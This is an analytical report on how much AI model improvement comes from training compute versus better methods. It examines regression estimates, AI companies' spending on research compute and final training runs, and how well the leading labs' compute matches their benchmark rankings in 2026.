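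Some of these savings depend on compute already used to train another model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller model to imitate the original. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP covers only that last stage. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five times as much as Flan-UL2. A company that already has the large model can make the small one with little additional compute, but a newcomer would first have to train the large one.

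### What if GPT-4.5 used less compute?

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The regression's figure of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, comes from a table of outside estimates by the analyst Alan D. Thompson (not the Thompson who co-wrote the study).

Alan D. Thompson (2026) says he starts with a guess at a model's parameter count, multiplies it by a typical ratio of tokens to parameters to get a token count, and refines the result using prices, chip supplies, rumours and jumps in benchmark scores. He treats a parameter estimate of 2 trillion as roughly 1 to 3 trillion. An error in the parameter count can carry over into the token count, and if both are twice too high, the compute estimate is four times too high.

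The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because MMLU-Pro is one of the benchmarks Thompson uses. If an analyst infers that a model is large partly because it scores well, a regression will show that large models score well.

The hardware evidence points to a much lower figure. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If the chips averaged 35% of that, the run took between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at peak speed for 165 days would have reached only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about a third of the figure in the regression. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and that he didn't expect one before 2027.

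Epoch AI's own list of large models gives an even lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, marked as low-precision. Epoch AI apparently estimated this from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known.

Each of these figures changes how much of the improvement over Llama 2 compute can claim. The contribution is 0.789 times the difference between the logarithms. For a tenfold lower figure, 10^26.6, that is 0.789 × (26.6 − 23.9), or 2.1:

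| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Contribution of compute | Share of the 2.5 gain | Left over for the individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 (used in the regression) | 2.9 | 115% | −1.3 |
| 4 × 10^26 (ten times lower) | 2.1 | 84% | −0.6 |
| 1 to 5 × 10^26 (from the hardware) | 1.7 to 2.2 | 66% to 87% | −0.1 to −0.6 |
| 6.4 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's list) | 1.5 | 59% | +0.1 |

Compute remains the largest contributor in every row, but it no longer explains the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 looks less wasteful. The last row deserves less weight because an estimate based on benchmark scores assumes that the model is about as efficient as others, which is partly why the leftover is near zero. The hardware estimate is better evidence, and under it factors other than compute account for 13% to 34% of the gain. This calculation changes only the estimate for GPT-4.5 and keeps the coefficient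 at 0.789, which would change slightly if other estimates in the data were also too high.

Mertens and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated their analysis without the 16 models that depended on Thompson's figures, leaving 793. DeepSeek V3 then became the top model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%. Compute still contributed more than any other factor to its improvement over Llama 2, at 1.5, and they conclude that their finding holds.

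Their rerun also has problems. The table of results gives a total improvement of 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the scores imply about 1.8 and the listed parts add up to 1.2. A more serious problem is that the compute figure for DeepSeek V3 is too high. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by all the parameters and the tokens gives 10^25.8 FLOP, the same figure as in the rerun. But parameters that aren't used for a given token require almost no operations. Counting only the active ones gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eighteenth of the rerun's figure. This is consistent with DeepSeek V3's absence from Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

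With the lower figure, DeepSeek used only about four times as much compute as Meta did for Llama 2. Compute then accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8 gain, a little over a quarter, and better methods account for the rest. The same mistake would make DeepSeek look inefficient in the table of developers, where it ranks last. It may also affect GPT-4.5, if that model is a mixture of experts and the estimate counts all its parameters.

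The rerun still doesn't support the claim that compute explains nearly everything at the frontier. Compute probably explains most of the gain for GPT-4.5, but probably not for the best open-weight model of the same period.

### Large models, reasoning models and the end date

The coefficient is lower for models trained with more compute, which matter most in a contest between leading companies. When the team split 122 models from major developers at the median of training compute, the coefficient was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. At 0.47, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to 61%, or from 90% to 93%. If a coefficient of 0.47 applied across the whole range from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, compute would contribute 1.7 with the original compute estimate and 1.3 with one ten times lower, about half of the improvement.

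Shared progress also looks larger in the upper half. Its term is 0.80, and dividing by the smaller coefficient gives an efficiency gain of about 50-fold, compared with 7.5-fold in the full sample. Each half has only 61 models, so neither number is precise, but both suggest that among large models, extra compute helps less and new methods help more than the headline figures imply.

Selection could bias the main coefficient in the other direction. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose how much compute to use according to how good their methods are. If a team saves its largest runs for the recipes that did best in small trials, its largest models will have both more compute and better recipes. The regression then attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute and underestimates progress in methods.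 If developers with poor methods compensate with more compute, the regression overestimates that progress. The developer terms remove part of this bias, but not the part that arises between models from the same company.

The regression also stops just as the relationship was changing. The team left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. That made sense for estimating the effect of training compute, but it removed some of the best models of the last period. When the team added them back, the shares of variance stayed the same. Progress at the frontier depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

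The data end in March 2025, a month after GPT-4.5 came out. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 12 points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because reasoning methods had cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. If Mertens and colleagues had ended their comparison with GPT-5, they would have found a larger improvement with a smaller increase in compute.

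Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once it could apply the new methods at that scale. Still, the best models were often not the ones with the most expensive training runs. Epoch AI noted that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing fivefold each year.

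### Other estimates of progress in methods

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) was the standard reference before this work. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured loss on samples of text instead of test scores. They used the Chinchilla scaling law, changed only so that the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow exponentially with the calendar year, even if the real ones stay the same. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Their rough extrapolation from 2014 to 2023, which uses a slightly faster rate pooled from their ten best-fitting equations, is that better methods were equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute.

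Real compute had grown about a millionfold over the same years. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, compute grew by 6 and methods by 4.3, so compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. When the team divided up the improvement in performance between pairs of models, they attributed 60% to 95% of it to compute. Compute therefore has the larger share under two different approaches, one based on loss and the other on test scores.

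The estimates of speed agree less well. The 7.5-fold gain found by Mertens and colleagues is about 3.5-fold a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, while the ECI scores gave a sixfold yearly gain. Epoch AI says the evidence points to a reduction of several times a year, "possibly even ten times or more", but warns that the estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. The uncertainty in the 2024 work by Ho and colleagues is wide enough to cover most of this disagreement. The version published at NeurIPS gives a 90% range of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, equivalent to a gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

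All these calculations assume that better methods give the same multiplier at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption and found that it fails for the most important innovation of the period. They first took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute each. Together they should have cut compute 21.7-fold, but their gains overlapped and the full set cut it only 7.9-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

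They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a series of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, and the team extrapolated that it would be 352-fold at compute levels typical of 2023. The Chinchilla correction, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360.

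At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations yield only about a 20-fold gain. Between that level and the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of a typical notable model in 2023, each tenfold increase in compute made the gain about 2.3 times as large, on average. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has helped developers with more compute more than those with less.

This gives some experimental support to Davidson's argument that a richer company gains more from a published method, but the support is indirect. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. The authors acknowledge that it is also sensitive to the slope they measured for LSTMs. Most of the effect comes from the switch to transformers, which every developer in the 809-model sample had presumably already made.

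Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their own data by letting the coefficient on compute change over time. If newer methods helped more at larger scales, the coefficient should have risen. It did rise, from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, but the increases were well within the margin of error and are too weak to show that the richest developers were pulling ahead in this way after 2022.

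Methods also depend on compute because developers have to test them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A regression that counts only the compute used in the final training run attributes everything learned from those experiments to shared progress or secret sauce.

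## How much of an AI company's spending goes into its models?

A company runs many experiments before it trains a new model, and they usually cost more than the final training run. It also pays for salaries, offices, advertising and serving its customers. Its spending can therefore double without its models getting better.

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI broke down the costs of Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the table, research compute covers experiments, data generation and all training. The amounts are in millions of dollars, with each item's share of total costs in brackets.

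| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

The Chinese figures are more reliable than the Anthropic ones. They come from the prospectuses that MiniMax and Z.ai published for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026, which had to include an accountant's report on the financial statements. The Anthropic figures come from the company's own projections, which the news site The Information reported in December 2025. Epoch AI calculated total spending by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion. It estimated inference spending from a reported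 gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers cost 60% of revenue. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

Some of the press-reported figures can now be checked. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and the filing includes audited accounts for 2025 (Strauss and O'Reilly 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). Compute and infrastructure cost $4.38 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Revenue in the last quarter was $2.04 billion, which *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) puts at 0.69 times the cost of compute. That quarter's compute therefore cost about $3 billion, bringing the year's total to about $7.3 billion. Epoch AI's two compute items add up to $6.8 billion, so the press reports were fairly close. But Sacra notes that Anthropic's figure covers more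 than serving customers, so it can't be used to confirm the split between research and inference.

The estimate of total costs looks less accurate. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, including an accounting charge of $34 billion. Adding the year's revenue to the other $8 billion suggests costs of about $12.6 billion, although a net loss can include items other than running costs. Epoch AI based its figure on a projected loss that left out depreciation and may have left out pay in shares. If the higher total is right, research compute was about a third of Anthropic's costs.

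OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. These figures come from leaked audited accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Separate press reports put OpenAI's compute bill at $16 billion. OpenAI's total costs were 2.7 to 3.5 times Anthropic's, but its compute bill was only 2.2 to 2.4 times as large. Comparing total budgets therefore exaggerates OpenAI's advantage in compute, the input that matters most for models.

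A company's costs also rise when customers use its models more. If Anthropic had served twice as many requests in 2025 at the same cost per request, its inference bill would have doubled to $5.4 billion and its total costs would have risen by 28%, without any extra spending on developing Claude.

### The final training run

Only a small part of research compute goes into the final training runs for released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this share for three companies. The last column below shows total spending on research compute divided by the cost of the final runs.

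| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share used by final runs | Research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

A quoted "cost to train" can be a tenth of the cost of developing the model, because it usually covers only the final training run, as with DeepSeek's figure for its V3 model. For every dollar OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, it spent another $9.40 on experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models it never released, not counting researchers' salaries.

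Final runs take up even less of a company's total costs. Multiplying the shares in the two tables gives about 10 cents of every dollar at MiniMax and 7 cents at Z.ai, although the periods differ slightly. Anthropic's final-run share is unknown. If it matched OpenAI's, final runs would have taken about 4 cents of each dollar Anthropic spent in 2025.

To get the shares, Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' research compute from their prospectuses and OpenAI's from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which used press reports. They then listed the models each company released in a period starting one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's research months before its release. For the Chinese models, they converted the training compute into dollars:

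cost = FLOP / (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Multiplying that rate by 3,600 gives the peak rate per hour. At 25% utilisation, meaning the chips achieve a quarter of their peak rate in practice, the run takes about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $2.2 million.

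Neither utilisation nor price is public, so Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for each. For pretraining, they mostly used utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. The cost of reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate. The article's main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20%, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%, and the appendix range would make that stage two to five times as expensive.

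MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training compute went into one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the research spending still includes research on Hailuo. Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax also conflict. Research compute is $142 million for nine months in the cost breakdown, but elsewhere it is $141 million for twelve months that include the same nine. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the other quarter, its share was about 17%.

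The shares also measure spending rather than computing work. Chips sit idle more during research, because experiments fail and researchers need time between runs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, final runs would have accounted for 9.6% of the spending but about 18% of the work, and most of the work would still have gone into other research.

### Capital expenditure and the companies that rent

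Capital expenditure is a poor measure of what a laboratory puts into its models, because the companies that buy most of the chips don't train the leading models. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). They were on course to spend $770 billion over the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of this money goes to maintenance and to capacity that isn't running yet. Much of the capacity also serves other customers.

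Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. Over the same six months it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Capital expenditure therefore understates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure by a factor of nearly nineteen.

The gap arises because AI laboratories rent data centres, so the up-front cost appears in the owners' accounts rather than their own. That cost is $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Since Anthropic's own capital expenditure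 stayed so low, most of that investment must be in other companies' accounts or still to come.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that, by Google's account, about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes business customers' use of Google's Gemini models, but also computing for competitors such as Anthropic, which has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting, according to Sacra. Because so little is known about how Google divides its chips, Epoch AI could only estimate Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

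Meta used about half of its AI chips in mid-2025 for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on services such as Instagram. It has since moved towards frontier models and begun renting extra capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Its capital expenditure is therefore an inexact measure of its spending on models, because it includes the chips used for recommender systems and excludes the rented ones.

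SpaceX, which now owns xAI, built two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, mainly for xAI's models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* describes the deal as a way to earn money from "dormant capacity". A competitor now uses much of the computing power that SpaceX paid for.

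Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Companies had bought chips equal to about 20 million H100s by then, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running, and the three laboratories had fewer than 4 million. Google's and Meta's laboratories used perhaps another 15%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as recommender systems and models for biology or robotics.

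A laboratory's compute bill also leaves out some of the computing that runs its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own hardware, and counting that hardware would add roughly 25% to OpenAI's total. But treating it as OpenAI's investment would be misleading, because Microsoft uses it to serve customers, not to develop OpenAI's next model. OpenAI also received only 20% of the revenue from these sales until April 2026 and has received none since, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

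### What the leading laboratories spend on compute

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its spending accelerated during 2026, from $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. Annualized, the third-quarter figure is about 91 times the 2023 figure, which is roughly fourfold growth a year.

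OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, from a higher base than Anthropic's. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its 2026 total will be about $29 billion. That would be 57% of OpenAI's, up from a little over 40% in 2025 according to press figures. If both growth rates continued, Anthropic's spending would catch up with OpenAI's in about two years.

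The two laboratories' combined total for 2026 is about $79 billion, roughly a tenth of the hyperscalers' projected capital expenditure. The comparison is loose because capital expenditure covers several years of computing up front, while rent covers one year at a time.

The final training run still looks like a small part of OpenAI's budget. Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Under Denain and Wu's formula and pretraining assumptions, that run would cost between $1.1 billion and $5.3 billion, or 2% to 11% of the $50 billion. OpenAI probably paid less per operation, because newer chips are more cost-effective than the H800, but this range covers only one of the models it released that year.

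Announced commitments are much larger than actual spending. In late September 2026, Dina reported that Anthropic had $518 billion of compute commitments that it largely could not cancel. A month later, Forlini (2026) gave a higher figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts. The amended November filing put all purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, including some that Anthropic signed after September. The totals differ partly because they include different things. Only $69.8 billion of the $895 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, and about half falls due after 2030.

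### When the researchers are customers too

Laboratories now use large amounts of inference for their own research. Researchers can have experiments carried out by coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct programs by themselves. OpenAI values its researchers' use of these agents at the prices it charges outside customers. By that measure, the median researcher used almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 worth a day in June and about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). He suspects the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the recent growth at a doubling roughly every month.

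At $600 a day and 250 working days a year, one researcher would use $150,000 worth of agents annually. A thousand such researchers would use $150 million worth, or 0.3% of OpenAI's planned compute spending. After six more monthly doublings, the total would be $9.6 billion, or about a fifth of that spending. These amounts overstate OpenAI's own costs, since customer prices normally include a profit margin. Heavy users could also raise the average well above the median.

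When a laboratory uses AI agents for research, its research spending is harder to separate from its inference spending. An agent that answers a customer and an agent that tests a training method both use inference, but only the second helps develop the next model. An outsider who counts all inference as the cost of serving customers will underestimate what the laboratory spends on research.

### What a dollar buys

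Google saves money by designing its own chips, but for laboratories that rent chips, the computing power a dollar buys depends on market prices and contract terms. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company that triples its spending in a year would normally get nearly four times the computing power. Renters don't always get that benefit. In the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for capacity, so a given budget bought 23% fewer hours.

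The price of compute also depends on when a company orders it. Strauss and O'Reilly write that Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which fixes most of its costs before it knows how much it will need. In the third quarter of 2026 it also bought $5 billion of short-term compute, about half of the quarter's total, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Its compute bill rose by 77% from the second quarter to the third. If short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, and Anthropic bought none in the second quarter, the amount of compute rose by only about 32%.

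The Colossus deal may be an example of such a premium. If Anthropic paid the full $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 alone, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, each would cost about $5.70 an hour. OpenAI's $16 billion bill for 2025 comes to roughly $2 an hour per H100-equivalent when spread over its growing capacity. The actual Colossus price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2. But it would fall to $2 only if Colossus 2 supplied another 550,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as both sites held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

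Long-term contracts can also waste money. Tully reports that 70% of the $630 billion in contracts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay for that capacity whether it uses it or not. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic has not disclosed how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use. Without those figures, outsiders can't reliably convert its compute bill into an amount of compute.

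Anthropic's compute bill will also become harder to compare from year to year. The company is starting to lease equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips. Accountants treat these leases more like equipment purchases and spread their cost over time, whereas Anthropic recorded its cloud services as an expense when the capacity became available. Spread evenly, the Broadcom leases alone would cost about $32 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of $39 billion for all of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

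## Do the companies with the most compute have the best models?

AI companies pay different prices for computing power, so their spending on it doesn't show exactly who has the most. Epoch AI has estimated five developers' computing capacity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had the most. Anthropic had about two thirds as much, yet it usually had the highest-scoring model between June and November 2026. Over those months, the correlation between the companies' compute and their models' scores ranged from almost perfect to slightly negative, mainly because of release dates and changes in the tests.

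| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 57% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 35% |

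Meta Superintelligence Labs is the unit that builds Meta's frontier models. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023.

Epoch AI estimated developers' computing capacity from their electrical power use where they had disclosed it, along with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own studies of large data centres. Only OpenAI has published its power use over several years. Its power use roughly tripled each year, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work with the same power. The estimates rise from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Google and Meta have the widest ranges because their chips also serve other businesses.

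The compute totals include chips used to serve users, which do little to improve the next model. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion users, while Anthropic's estimated spending implies that about 60% of its compute went to research. If capacity followed spending, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100-equivalents for research, or 82% of OpenAI's roughly 870,000. The totals therefore exaggerate OpenAI's advantage in research.

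### Ranking the five companies

In Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (17 July 2026), Anthropic's best model scored 60, OpenAI's 59, SpaceXAI's 54 and Meta's 51. Models from two Chinese developers also scored above 50, but none of Google's did.

By November Google had moved up to third of the five companies. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. A slide that Willison reproduced shows it scoring 61, about one point below GPT-6.2 Astra. Meta, which the table puts fourth, and SpaceXAI were further back. Neither had a model above 50 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index in late October.

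| Company | Rank by compute | Rank by model, July | d² | Rank by model, November | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 18 | | 6 |

Spearman's formula turns these totals into rank correlations:

July: ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/120 = 0.1

November: ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/120 = 0.7

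If SpaceXAI was ahead of Meta in November, the total is 8 and ρ is 0.6. Someone who checked in July would have concluded that compute hardly matters, but if they had checked again in November, they would have concluded that it matters a lot.

Five companies are too few to support either conclusion. There are 120 ways to order them, and 57 match the compute ranking at least as well as the July order did. Chance alone would give a correlation of 0.1 or more nearly half the time, 0.6 or more about 18% of the time, and 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Researchers often require a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. With five companies, that means a correlation of at least 0.9. A correlation of 0.6 would meet the same standard with about nine companies.

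The compute ranking is uncertain too. If Google had more compute than OpenAI, which Epoch AI's range allows, the July correlation falls to −0.2 and the November one to 0.6. If Google had less than Anthropic, the correlations rise to 0.5 and 0.9.

But Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic had the best model in both months, so no plausible correction to the estimates would make the rankings by compute and by model quality match exactly.

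The estimates describe capacity at the end of 2025, so they also fit July better than November. Anthropic has expanded quickly since then. Its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 79% of OpenAI's planned quarterly average for the year, up from a little over 40% in 2025. Some of that money went on expensive short-term capacity, so the gap in actual compute probably narrowed less than the gap in spending.

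### Release dates and changing tests

Repeating the calculation for other dates with the same compute estimates gives an even wider range of results. Tied companies each get the average of the ranks they share.

| Date | Index | Order of the companies' best models | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2026 | ECI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 0.9 |
| 17 July | Artificial Analysis | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Meta, Google | 0.1 |
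| Early September | Artificial Analysis | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (tied), Google | −0.3 |
| Soon afterwards | Artificial Analysis, version 4.3 | Anthropic and OpenAI (tied), Meta, then SpaceXAI and Google in either order | 0.3 or 0.6 |
| Mid-November | Artificial Analysis, version 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, then Meta and SpaceXAI in either order | 0.6 or 0.7 |

The high June correlation depends on very small differences in score. Epoch AI scored OpenAI 0.3 points above Anthropic and Google 0.5 points above Meta, and both gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty in each score. Reversing the order of either pair lowers the correlation to 0.7, and reversing both lowers it to 0.5.

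SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and OpenAI and Meta released new models within the next two days. Google had no comparable model ready. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it had still not been released in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The Flash models are designed to be fast and cheap, and the best of them ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index.

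Without Google, the correlation for the other four companies is 0.6 in July and 0.6 or 0.8 in November, so Google's missing flagship accounts for most of the difference between the two months. In the autumn, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appeared at the top of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google had moved up from tenth place in about two months.

Models generally don't hold the lead for long. GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. Because five companies release models at different times, the ranking on any given day partly reflects which of them released one most recently.

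In early September, the correlation between compute and model performance was negative. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, behind only two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), five points below Claude Fable 5.1. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 had also scored 61 in August.

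Then Artificial Analysis changed its tests. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and Muse Spark 1.3 fell to 48, according to the newsletter The Code. The correlation became positive again, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same top models as before.

Something similar happened in October. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported on 13 October that Meta's newest model had scored 56, three points above GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis released version 5, which gave GPT-6 Astra 57 and Meta's model no more than 50. The new version draws 60% of its score from private questions or answers, which developers can't train on, so a model tuned to published tests would score lower. But Artificial Analysis also removed three tests and added two, so the drop doesn't show that Meta had tuned its model this way.

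Rankings also depend on how long testers let a model work. Artificial Analysis normally ranks models at their highest effort settings. At that setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5 of its index and cost $10.04 per task. At low effort, it scored 35 and cost $0.98 per task. Meta's Muse Ember, a much cheaper model, scored 36 at its highest setting. The same trained model can therefore lead the index or rank below a budget model, depending on how much inference compute it uses.

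### How much difference should compute make?

Differences in compute among these five companies are too small to explain most of the differences between their models. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. If ten times the training compute adds about nine ECI points, as the Llama models suggest, 2.8 times adds only about four. The table applies this calculation to all five companies, assuming that they use equally good methods and put the same share of their compute into training.

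| Company and best model in June 2026 | Released | ECI | Points behind OpenAI | Expected from compute alone | Points behind the best model when released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
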